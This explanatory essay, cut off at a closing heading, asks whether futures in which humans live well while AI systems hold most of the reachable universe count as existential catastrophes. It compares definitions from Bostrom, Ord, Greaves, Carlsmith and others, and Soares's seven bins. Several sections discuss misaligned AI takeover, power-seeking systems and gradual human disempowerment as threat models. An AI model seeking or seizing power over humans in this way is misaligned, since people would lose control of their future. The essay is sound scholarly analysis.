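# When humans keep a large share of the universe's resources after advanced AI: success or catastrophe?

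## What exactly is being classified?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would outperform the most capable people at nearly every intellectual task, including science and strategy. Debate about its long-run effects often focuses on whether humanity dies out or stays in charge, but there are outcomes in between. For example, AI systems might control most of the matter and energy that could ever be reached from Earth, and leave the rest to people who live long, happy lives. Humanity would have survived and thrived in that world, but it would also have lost nearly everything it could have had. People who agree on both points can still disagree about whether such a future is a success or a catastrophe.

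The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a future of this sort is a likely result of current AI development. A mature superintelligence would have no practical use for people, and so no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. Keeping them alive and comfortable would take some matter and computing power, but only a trivial part of what it had. Even a slight concern for human welfare, which training on human writing might instil, could then be enough to give people good lives on a tiny share of the universe. One reader replied that people would not necessarily receive these resources just because so little was needed, since a billionaire could give any particular stranger a couple of dollars without noticing and still does not do so.

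Alignment is the work of building AI systems whose aims match what their makers, or people in general, would want on reflection. A system with other aims is misaligned. An AI takeover is an outcome in which systems that do not share human aims decide how the world runs, whether or not humans survive. It can happen without a coup. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 conference paper, describes a slow route in which AI replaces human labour and thought in one domain after another until people can no longer win their influence back. Permanent disempowerment is an outcome in which humanity survives, perhaps in comfort, but can never regain control over most of the future.

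### How much there is to share

The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever settle or affect. It is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, so even light leaving Earth today would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, also use 20 billion galaxies and treat one star system as about one part in 10²² of the whole. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated only about 4 billion galaxies.

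Speed explains part of the gap. Ord's sphere marks the limit for light, while Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far small self-copying probes would get if a fixed launcher fired them at 99% of the speed of light and they then coasted. The expansion of space slows the probes as they coast, so they reach only about 13.3 billion light years, and a sphere of that radius has a little over half the volume of Ord's. Most of the remaining difference comes from the galaxy count. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed about 170 billion "bright" galaxies in the observable universe, the same number that *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues, 2005) gives for galaxies above a set luminosity. Ord used a later density estimate that is not restricted to bright galaxies and implies about 400 billion in the same volume. He also rounded his total up from 17.5 billion to reflect the uncertainty.

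Slower probes would reach far fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 80% of light speed could reach about 760 million galaxies, and those launched at 50% could reach 116 million. Ord adds that the limits on reach depend on the standard cosmological model and may not hold if that model is wrong about dark energy. Galaxies are also only a rough measure of resources, since about 98% of matter is either dark matter or thin gas between galaxies, and it may be impossible to use either.

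The choice of estimate matters little for questions about shares. One galaxy is a tiny share whether the total is 4 billion galaxies or 20 billion, and half of the galaxies is the same share under either estimate.

Neither the energy required nor delay seems likely to keep humanity from claiming most of this. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that collectors around the Sun could gather enough energy in about six hours to launch probes at every galaxy in range. Ord calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so waiting a million years would forfeit roughly 0.02% of it. A rival could be a bigger obstacle. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that alien competitors, if there are any, would start from astronomical distances, whereas AI systems built on Earth would start from the same place as humans and compete for the same galaxies.

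### Owning, controlling, and having one's values carried out

The statement that humans "keep half of the universe" is ambiguous. It can mean that they own half, with legal or customary title to it and perhaps an income from it. It can mean that they control half, so that what happens there depends on their decisions. Or it can mean that half is used for what they value, whoever owns or controls it.

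People can keep owning resources after they lose control of the economy. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, pictured people as a "useless head of state" presiding over a machine economy that they do not understand. He had no decisive argument that they would stop drawing a small rent from it, but he was also unsure that AI systems would keep respecting their property. The paper on gradual disempowerment explains why human values might then lose influence too. People steer institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also tend to suit people because they cannot run without human work and participation. AI that replaces human workers weakens both kinds of influence.

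People could stay in control and still not get what they would want on reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. A generation might lock in its opinions before thinking them through, or AI advisers with biased training might nudge people towards convenient conclusions, such as that digital minds (minds that run on computers and may have experiences or interests that matter morally) are mere tools.

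An outcome could also be good even though humans own and control little. A note in MacAskill (2025), *Better Futures*, the collection that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, allows that AI systems might run society and still bring about a near-best future, provided that they converge on the right moral view and act on it. Humans might have no complaint about that result.

The "human share" is the fraction of the reachable universe's matter and energy that humans and the successors they endorse control. Successors are included because a civilisation that lasts billions of years may contain few biological humans or none. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly includes minds that were never human in the future of humanity, but excludes alien AI systems unless that future civilisation, on reflection, endorses them as a good part of itself. The share need not be a separate region of space.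 One commenter on the essay suggests that it could be a portion of the computing that goes on everywhere.

### Six reference futures

Theories of value are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. These six cases differ in who decides, how much of the universe's resources they control, and how well they use them.

1. Humans and their AI systems use the whole reachable universe nearly as well as possible.
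2. Humans hold half of the reachable universe and use it well. AI systems with other aims hold the other half.
3. Humans flourish in one galaxy. AI systems with other aims hold all the rest.
4. Common-sense utopia exists around the Sun, and the rest of the reachable universe stays unused.
5. Humans control the whole reachable universe but use it badly.
6. AI systems with other aims hold everything, and humans are extinct.

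"Hold" here means control, so a paper title to half the galaxies would not turn future 6 or future 3 into future 2.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the example of a common-sense utopia to test the idea that abundance and freedom are about all one could ask for. In this utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy, and they can live on Earth or beyond it. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they choose freely among many cultures and communities. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

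Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so the human part of future 3 may be hundreds of billions of times larger than the human part of common-sense utopia (future 4). Anyone who still thinks future 3 is worse must be objecting to what the AI systems do with the rest of the resources, or to the fact that they took them, rather than to how little humans have.

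In future 5, as in future 1, humans keep all the resources, and they may be perfectly content. "Badly" means far below what the same resources could have achieved. Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples include a civilisation that treats vast numbers of digital minds as property, so that they live much worse than they might have. Another fills space with blissful "happiness machines", which is a mistake if wellbeing also requires things like autonomy and growth. A third cultivates rich and striving lives, which is a mistake if only the quality of experience matters. The inhabitants might never find out that they had made either mistake.

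### A scale built from gambles

Ranking the six futures doesn't show how far apart they are. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the distances on a scale where extinction has the value 0 and the best feasible future has the value 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, based on the probabilities a well-informed observer would assign.

Every other future gets its number from a comparison with a gamble. Take some future F for certain, and set against it a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction with probability 1 − p. If p is close to 1 the gamble is better, and if p is close to 0 the certain future is better (as long as F is itself better than extinction and worse than the best feasible future). Somewhere in between lies a p at which the two are equally good, and that p is the value of F:

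v(F) = p

A future is therefore worth 0.5 if it is as good as a fair coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Someone who thinks future 3 is better than that coin toss values it above 0.5. A person would value it below 0.001 if they thought it was worse than a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly-great" and one worth more than 0.9 "near-best", or a eutopia. The thresholds are only labels. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is as large a gain as going from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second crosses a threshold.

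The scale compares a future with the best that could have happened, so a low score does not mean that anyone lives badly. Futures full of suffering can score below 0. The score also depends on the moral view used to assign it. In an illustration with invented figures, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia 0.0001 on a view that sets no limit to total value and 0.8 on views that cap it. Attitudes to risk also affect the scores, because the scores are derived from gambles. Two people may admire the same happy society around the Sun equally but score it differently because one of them thinks it far worse to risk losing such a society in a gamble.

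The scale only fits moral views on which any two prospects can be compared and the comparisons obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). A view on which some futures are incomparable may yield no number. However, the scale does not assume that people should always bring about the best outcome. Someone can believe that a gamble with humanity's survival is the better prospect and also that nobody has the right to take it.

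Moorhouse and MacAskill set the zero point at extinction, which they define as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. In future 6, humans are gone, but the AI systems that replace them may be morally valuable successors. If these systems have experiences, projects or relationships that matter, future 6 is worth more than 0, perhaps much more. If their existence is mostly suffering, it is worth less than 0.

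Greaves makes a similar point in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* when she asks why human extinction would be so much worse than the extinction of another species. If the reason is human intelligence and sentience, a species that took over from humans might have those properties too. She therefore considers replacing "human species" in her definition with "intelligent and sentient life". MacAskill's introduction to *Better Futures*, by contrast, counts both permanent disempowerment and extinction as a near-total loss of value. For future 3, that verdict holds only if humans keep very little and the AI systems also do very little of value with nearly everything else.

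## When does a flourishing future count as an existential catastrophe?

Philosophers who write about existential catastrophe treat premature human extinction as the clearest case, but they also want the term to cover outcomes that people survive but that are about as bad. A future in which people live well on a small part of the universe might be such an outcome, but whether it counts depends on which of several proposed definitions is used.

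### Curtailed potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he defined an existential risk as the danger of an outcome that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four classes. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives thanks to technology. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but achieves only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, civilization drifts slowly and irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule degree.

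Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* changed "potential" to "potential for desirable future development" and redefined the classes of existential risk in terms of technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2024) summarise the four new classes in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research. Humanity may go extinct before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it (permanent stagnation). It may also reach maturity in an irredeemably flawed way (flawed realisation), or reach it but come to ruin before fulfilling its potential (subsequent ruination).

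Extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe that requires anyone to die, and a flawed realisation can occur even if everyone is happy. One of Bostrom's shrieks is a repressive, stable world government whose mistaken religious or ethical convictions lead it to realise only a very small part of the good that a posthuman world could contain. It counts as a shriek because of that shortfall, not the repression, and the shortfall could be just as large under a government that every citizen adored. His example of a crunch is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which society keeps most of its members content with conditioning and drugs. Future 5, in which humans control everything and use it badly, can therefore be a flawed realisation even if all of its inhabitants are delighted with it.

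Future 3, where humans keep one galaxy, also looks like a shriek if the AI systems do little of value with the rest. Bostrom lists takeover by a flawed superintelligence among the shrieks. Future 6 is harder to classify, because the AI systems that outlive humanity are arguably "Earth-originating intelligent life" themselves. Still, Bostrom classifies a superintelligence killing everyone by turning the solar system into a calculating device as a bang.

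Whether future 4, common-sense utopia, counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition depends largely on why the other galaxies stay empty. It counts if something prevents people from ever using them. If people remain free to go but never do, they have kept their potential without using it, and the definition's word "curtail" fits that case poorly.

Future 2 doesn't fit the 2002 wording well, because "extremely narrow" and "minuscule" do not describe half of the universe. It would be a shriek only if half of the resources yielded a tiny part of the achievable value.

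Bostrom conceded that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, a problem he did not try to resolve. He pointed out that many people want very much not to die, which might suggest that a desirable posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people now alive. By that standard, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today would die before it. The same standard would favour future 3 if the AI systems gave everyone now alive a long and enhanced life in the one human galaxy.

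### Who belongs to humanity

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition needs no separate clause for extinction, since an extinct humanity has no potential left.

"Humanity" has a wider sense here than usual. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord's explanation. He singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. He adds that if people give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them too.

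This makes a large difference to future 2. If its AI systems can weigh moral arguments and change course, humanity in Ord's sense holds both halves of the universe, and the size of the human share no longer settles whether any potential has been lost. If the systems instead pursue a fixed target that no argument could change, half of the universe has passed to something outside humanity. Whether the systems have feelings does not determine whether they belong to Ord's "humanity". Minds that could suffer but could not weigh moral reasons would fall outside it, though he would still count what happened to them, because he does not think that only humans matter.

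Ord's wide sense includes agents that people create but not aliens that arose independently. The Convergence Analysis post considers dropping this restriction, so that an existential catastrophe would be the loss of potential for value anywhere in the universe. The end of humanity might then not be a catastrophe if aliens went on to use the galaxies well. The post rejects this definition and instead accepts the odd implication that an existential catastrophe might, in theory, not be bad at all.

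Greaves also sets unrelated aliens aside, but she is more open to successors than Ord is. She imagines AI systems without feelings that replace humanity and then create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. In her view, this need not be an existential catastrophe. Future 6 could take this form.

### The best future still open, or the expected one?

Ord deliberately did not choose a measure of humanity's potential. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) quotes a footnote in which he suggests two possible measures. One is the value of the best future still open to us. A catastrophe would then occur when that future is worth just a small fraction of the best one we could previously have reached. The other is the expected value of the future (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) if humanity followed the best possible policy.

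A simpler measure drops the assumption about policy. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Their example is a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. The takeover seems like a catastrophe, but if a catastrophe requires permanent loss, it would be odd to call the takeover one if humanity later escaped. Under their definition, it is a catastrophe because it eliminates most of the expected value. Losing the remaining chance of escape would be a second catastrophe.

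The two measures can disagree completely about a half share. Take the scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future 1, and suppose for simplicity that value is proportional to what humans hold and that the AI systems add nothing. Future 1 is then worth 1, future 2 is worth 0.5 and future 6 is worth 0. Say that humanity currently has a 20% chance of future 1 and an 80% chance of future 6. The best future still open is worth 1, and the expected value is

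0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

Now suppose humans and AI systems reach an irreversible settlement that guarantees future 2. The value of the best future still open falls from 1 to 0.5, while the expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Measured by the best open future, humanity has lost half of its potential, which is an existential catastrophe if half counts as a large fraction. But the rise in expected value makes the settlement what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. It also meets Greaves's requirement that the increase be at least comparable to the expected value that existed already, since it adds 0.3 to 0.2.

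The settlement looks worse if the earlier prospects were better. If the chance of future 1 had been 90%, the settlement would have lowered the expected value from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of about 44%. In general, it lowers an earlier expected value E by a fraction 1 − 0.5/E. Because E cannot be much above 1, a secure half share can never lower the expected value by much more than half.

Greaves gives two reasons for not measuring potential by the best future that remains open. First, hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity, so potential in this sense might never fall. Second, a future can remain open while becoming much less likely. If a dictatorship takes over and has a 1% chance of being overthrown, the best future is still possible but very unlikely. Carlsmith raises the same worry about AI. Excellent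 futures are "open" to an AI system that rules the universe in the sense that it could bring them about if it wanted to, just as jumping out of a window is open to him. In future 3, the AI systems could hand back the galaxies but never will, so it would be little comfort that better futures remain open in this sense.

Ord's other suggestion, the expected value under the best possible policy, fares no better with Greaves. Many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes exactly because nobody expects humanity to follow anything like the best policy in them. She concludes that potential, properly understood, comes to the same thing as expected value, and proposes that an event C is an existential catastrophe if

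E(V) − E(V after C) > α × [E(V) − E(V after X)]

Here V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction below 1. The left side is the expected value that C would destroy. The bracket on the right is the value that extinction would destroy, which Greaves uses to measure the worth of humanity's future. Value that would exist with or without us, such as the happiness of distant aliens, cancels out.

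Carlsmith notes that definitions of this kind might count a piece of bad news as an existential catastrophe. For example, learning that the universe is much smaller than anyone had thought would lower the expected value of the future. Greaves avoids this by asking what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal. In her example, a dictatorship has used powerful AI to make its rule permanent, but only an inner circle knows. The public then finds out and loses hope. Greaves calculates the value "after C", where C is the event, by counterfactual imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world without C to the worlds that would have resulted if C had happened. Since the discovery would not cause the regime's rule to become permanent, imaging on it leaves the probability of permanent rule unchanged.

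The dependence on earlier expectations is harder to remove. Greaves points out that if a bad outcome is already close to certain, its arrival changes expected value very little and so is not an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI takeover is almost inevitable would have to accept that takeover is not one. Two people could also agree on how good future 2 is but disagree about whether its arrival was a catastrophe, because one had been more hopeful. We could instead judge an outcome against how things stood before anything had determined it, as Greaves suggests for catastrophes that everyone already knows about, but this helps only if humanity's prospects were once good.

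### Losing power to AI systems

Carlsmith's report sets out a six-step argument that power-seeking AI systems might cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. The last step of the argument is that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be such a catastrophe. He treats this premise as open to dispute. Anyone who is optimistic about what the AI systems would do with the future should think that less value would be lost if humans lost power to them.

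Carlsmith rejects one reason for optimism, that all sufficiently intelligent minds will discover what is right and act on it. If you build an AI system to lose at chess, he argues, making it more intelligent will not lead it to try to win instead, or to reduce poverty, even once it understands what people mean by "right". He finds other grounds for optimism harder to judge, such as that intelligent agents might have strategic reasons to cooperate, or that the systems might be conscious, happy or partly aligned by default. But he thinks it unwise to rely on strategic reasons for kindness when the AI systems are much more powerful than humans.

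Futures 2 and 3 don't quite match Carlsmith's premise, because humans keep some power in both. He discusses power-sharing separately and briefly. Humans might settle for a compromise with a misaligned system because they were unable to remove it, or unwilling to make the sacrifices that removal would require. Carlsmith suspects that the situation would already be dire by then, and he doubts that the compromise would last, since systems that had seized power once would still have reasons and opportunities to seize more. That risk lowers the value of any real agreement to divide the universe. If there were a 40% chance that the AI systems would later take the human half as well, leaving nothing of value, the agreement in the example above would be worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, which is still better than 0.2.

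How humans come to share power also matters to Carlsmith. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI systems, and he thinks that sharing power with them may ultimately be the right path, especially if they are conscious and cooperative. But he wants people to choose that path knowingly, not to have it forced on them. A definition of existential catastrophe based purely on the value of outcomes leaves out this condition, so a chosen division of power and a forced one would count the same if they led to exactly the same future. Someone who thinks the forced division is worse must either include how it came about in the value of the outcome, or object to it on grounds other than existential catastrophe.

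### How much is "drastic"?

All of these definitions are vague about how much must be lost. Bostrom requires a "drastic" loss, Ord refers to "destruction", and Cotton-Barratt and Ord refer to a "large fraction". Greaves says α might be 90%, but 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept she is defining is vague in the same way.

Whether a partial human share counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on how large a loss must be to count as drastic. Suppose again that value is proportional to the resources humans hold, that the AI systems add nothing, and that humanity could have had all 20 billion galaxies in Ord's estimate. If a drastic loss is anything over 50%, humans suffer a catastrophe when they keep fewer than 10 billion galaxies, and future 2 is exactly at the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, they need to keep only 2 billion to avoid catastrophe.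 At 99.9% they need only 20 million, so humans could lose 99.5% of the universe, keep 100 million galaxies, and not suffer an existential catastrophe. Future 3 is a catastrophe at all three thresholds because humans keep only one galaxy.

Whether a shortfall counts as drastic depends just as much on the theory of value as on the threshold. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's invented scores, common-sense utopia falls 99.99% short of the best feasible future on a view that sets no upper limit on value, which is drastic by all three thresholds. On views that set a limit, it falls 20% short, which isn't drastic by any of them.

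*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, quotes a remark by Bostrom that explains why he may not have needed a precise threshold. He thought the concept most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if their value varies continuously. If every likely future were worth either 0.95 or 0.001, thresholds of 50% and 90% would sort them identically. A future in which humans keep half of the universe's resources falls between the two groups. The essay argues that such middling outcomes are a real possibility, because different groups may divide the universe's resources among themselves.

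The same essay describes a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity but conserves people as people conserve giant pandas, and calls the result an existential catastrophe. The example stipulates that this future has almost no value, so it doesn't settle the verdict on future 3, where the dispute is over whether a galaxy of flourishing humans, with AI systems all around it, has almost no value.

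The essay also challenges the idea that only drastic losses matter. Its example is a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. On those figures, the government would do more harm than good, although a 5% loss is not drastic. The objection is to Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that puts avoiding existential catastrophe first. But it also shows that a future can involve an enormous loss without counting as an existential catastrophe, since 5% of the reachable universe is about a billion galaxies.

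### Catastrophes without victims or events

Nobody in common-sense utopia is badly off. The people who might have lived in other galaxies never exist, so it is hard to say they have been harmed. "Catastrophe" can therefore seem like the wrong word for future 4.

Greaves discusses a principle that would support this reaction. It requires an existential catastrophe to contain much of its own badness, as ordinary catastrophes do. The 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, for example, includes the deaths it caused. She rejects the principle because even the standard examples of existential catastrophe would fail it. On her account, extinction or permanent dictatorship is so bad mostly because of the value missing from the whole of the future, which far outweighs whatever people suffer at the time. Her benchmark is a painless extinction, so she is not trying to measure suffering.

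Someone who thinks that missing value is no loss to anyone will not accept this argument. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it prevents future people from being born. On that view, nothing has gone wrong in future 4. Greaves explicitly assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad and measures other events against it. If that assumption is false, her definition no longer picks out very bad events, and she thinks one would need a different benchmark.

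Future 4 might also come about without any particular event, if people simply never leave the neighbourhood of the Sun. Greaves suggests that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, whereas never founding one is not. One could then call space settlement a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe. A treaty that permanently closed the galaxies to settlement could still count as a catastrophe, because it would be an event that made settlement far less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition turns every missed eucatastrophe into a catastrophe, because it compares humanity with the most optimistic future it could reach. They find this unnatural. Few people would say that a catastrophe had occurred on a planet where life might have arisen but never did.

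A slow loss of control raises a related problem. Suppose people give up influence to AI systems in a hundred small steps, each of which removes 3% of the remaining expected value. No step comes near a 50% threshold, but about 95% of the value is gone by the end (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Bostrom's whimpers cover such losses, since he describes them as gradual. A definition in terms of events can cover them only if the whole process counts as one event. Under an alternative definition from Greaves, a catastrophe has occurred between two times if the expected value, calculated using objective chances, has fallen by enough. She mildly prefers her other definition, because it is unclear which scientific description of the world should supply the chances. For gradual disempowerment, though, comparing two dates seems more natural than looking for a single catastrophic step.

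### Whose idea of potential?

Cremer and Kemp think that these definitions rest on an unstated moral outlook that few people share. They call it the techno-utopian approach and divide it into three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that exploring forms of life beyond the present human one is valuable. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total wellbeing, which favours creating more happy people. Strong longtermism, as they describe it, holds that in some situations we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the long-run future.

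Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that this is a minority outlook. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association with 760 responses, 90% of respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The second survey shows only who joins a transhumanist association. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept the ideas, and that an unpopular view may be correct. They object that studying dangers to everyone through the values of a few is risky and undemocratic.

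Their most telling example is close to future 4. They point out that, on Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress has suffered an existential catastrophe, just as it would have in a nuclear war that killed everyone. Greaves reserves the category for events that are close to as bad as extinction or worse, which limits how far a defender could reply that two events in the same category need not be equally bad. Anyone who puts the peaceful billion years in that category has to say that it is at least close to as bad as extinction, which most people would probably find bizarre.

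A better reply is that the later definitions leave the values open. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write that "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could count as a catastrophe. A person who cares most about justice, or about the continuation of human traditions, can use that value in the definition and may find that future 4 has lost very little. Cremer and Kemp accept that this works in theory, but argue that in practice writers treat space settlement and enhanced minds as what is valuable, and that an abstract definition makes those commitments harder to see than Bostrom's explicit one did. They add that no one can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is.

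Defenders also say that people need not be utilitarians to care about existential risk. *Ethics of existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Ord gives five moral foundations for reducing it, including the loss of the future, the suffering of people alive at the time, and what we owe to the past. *Beyond Existential Risk* maintains that a wide variety of moral views lead to strong longtermism without totalism or utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp reply that concern for virtue or for obligations between generations explains why people should worry about extinction, but not why most value should lie in the deep future. This reply has some force for the reference futures. Concern for people alive at the time gives everyone a reason to fear the extinction in future 6, if it comes violently, but much less reason to regret the unused galaxies in future 4.

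Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of what kind of future is desirable. Greaves is not convinced that a value-free definition would help. The only one available is extinction, and it leaves out permanent dictatorship, which nearly everyone would want to include. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers list the dystopias that most theories of value reject before trying to agree on what humanity's potential is. Permanent dictatorship would surely be on that list, but common-sense utopia would not. It is hard to see how a future in which humans control half of the universe could be on it either, unless the AI systems were filling the other half with suffering.

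## How do existing scales grade a comfortable humanity that does not hold most of the universe?

A definition of existential catastrophe only separates futures that are catastrophes from those that are not. Several people have graded the long-run future more finely or put probabilities on parts of it. Their schemes differ most over futures in which people live well while AI systems hold nearly everything else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on whether alignment succeeds. If that view is right, there is little need to grade the outcomes between future 1 and future 6.

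### Seven bins

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2022 he and Rob Bensinger sorted possible futures into seven bins, graded by what becomes of our "universe-shard", the reachable universe minus any territory that alien civilisations defend. The right-hand column below shows where the six reference futures fall, assuming that value grows with resources and that AI systems with other aims produce nothing of value.

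| Bin | Benchmark | Reference future |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 1 |
| Weak Utopia | Loses 5% or more, but is at least as good as filling the shard with glorious, merely human civilisations | 2 |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling the shard with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 5, if the lives are ordinary and happy |
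| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty shard, with a lot of conscious experience | 3 and 4 |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 6 |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty shard | 5, if it contains enough suffering |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | None |

On Soares's scale, a universe full of merely human lives can't reach the top bin, however good the lives are. He thinks the best futures would contain new kinds of minds that realise human ideals better than our present brains can. His second benchmark describes glorious human civilisations with more guardrails than ours, far fewer pointless misfortunes, and people who come closer to fulfilling their potential. These civilisations occupy every reachable galaxy but still fall at least 5% short of what was possible. Filling the same galaxies with lives only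 as good as a fairly happy one today would rate no higher than Pretty Good.

The bins don't specify how many galaxies humans need for each grade, but simple assumptions give an answer. Suppose that value is proportional to the human share and that humans use it nearly as well as possible, so that a share s is worth s on a scale where the best future is 1. Let h be the value of a shard full of glorious human civilisations and m the value of a shard full of ordinary happy lives. Then the future is a

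- Strong Utopia if s ≥ 0.95
- Weak Utopia if h ≤ s < 0.95
- Pretty Good if m ≤ s < h

and some kind of "meh" if s is below m. With the invented values h = 0.01 and m = 0.001, humans would need 200 million of the 20 billion galaxies for a Weak Utopia and 20 million for Pretty Good. Future 2 is a Weak Utopia as long as h is no more than a half. Future 3, with one galaxy, would be Pretty Good only if the best use of matter were at least 20 billion times better than filling it with ordinary happy lives. Otherwise it is a Conscious Meh, next to future 4.

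A future with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people is rated "Meh", an odd word for it, because the rating uses a full universe as the benchmark and assumes that value grows with resources. The bins themselves do not require that assumption. One reader gave up assigning probabilities to the bins because they could not tell whose idea of value to use, and was told to use their own. Someone who thinks a small happy civilisation achieves most of what matters can therefore rate future 4 higher without disputing any of the benchmarks.

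It also matters who holds the other galaxies, because the shard excludes territory that aliens already defend but includes territory that AI systems from Earth take. Humanity could therefore share the universe with aliens and still reach Strong Utopia, while anything those AI systems take counts as lost. Soares suspects that meeting aliens would make the future better than being alone, even though it would leave humans with less, because he values the encounter itself and thinks fairness may turn out to be an important human value. But if our shard were three times as large as our neighbours', he would not hand over a third of it to make the two equal, because he expects most of the value in a mixed universe to come from humans and from their dealings with the aliens.

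### Why a happy universe without superintelligence gets a low grade

Soares gave rough probabilities for the bins under four scenarios. In the first, humans succeed in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the second, they never build it and never radically amplify their own intelligence. In the third, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem takes over our shard of the universe. In the fourth, humans build misaligned superintelligence. He called the numbers off-the-cuff and expected to find some of them inconsistent if he thought longer.

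For humans who never build superintelligence, his odds for the seven bins, from best to worst, are about 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1 : 0. That gives the two utopias about 18% together and Unconscious Meh about 42%. He expects misaligned AI to produce, by default, a universe with almost nothing of value. He gives Strong Dystopia less than half a percent in every scenario. His vague intuition is that value falls by a large factor at each step from aligned superintelligence to unaided humans, to random aliens, to misaligned AI.

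Aliens account for much of the low grade Soares gives unaided humans. Humanity seems to have appeared fairly early in the universe's history, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became feasible. Soares takes this as some evidence that life arises readily and that expanding civilisations will leave no room for latecomers. He gives 4-to-1 odds that humans without superintelligence would eventually lose their galaxies, either to evolved aliens or to AI that aliens built and failed to control. He is much more optimistic if nobody interferes, and in that case considers a Weak Utopia five times as likely as a Strong one and fifty times as likely as a Weak Dystopia.

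He would still call that second, safer version a huge tragedy compared with what was possible. He argues that human brains, which can hold fewer than ten things in working memory, are poorly equipped to answer the hard question of what the future should look like. Enormous numbers of people working together for a very long time could do part of what a superintelligence would do. But ruling out greater intelligence would close off most of the kinds of mind and life that anyone might explore, and his default guess is that the result would be orders of magnitude worse. He wants humanity to delay superintelligence until people know how to align it, and then to build it.

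On Soares's scale, humans can keep the whole universe, run it themselves, live happily and still lose most of its value. So the small share humans hold in future 3 can't be the only reason he grades it low.

### Doom at 20% or at 46%

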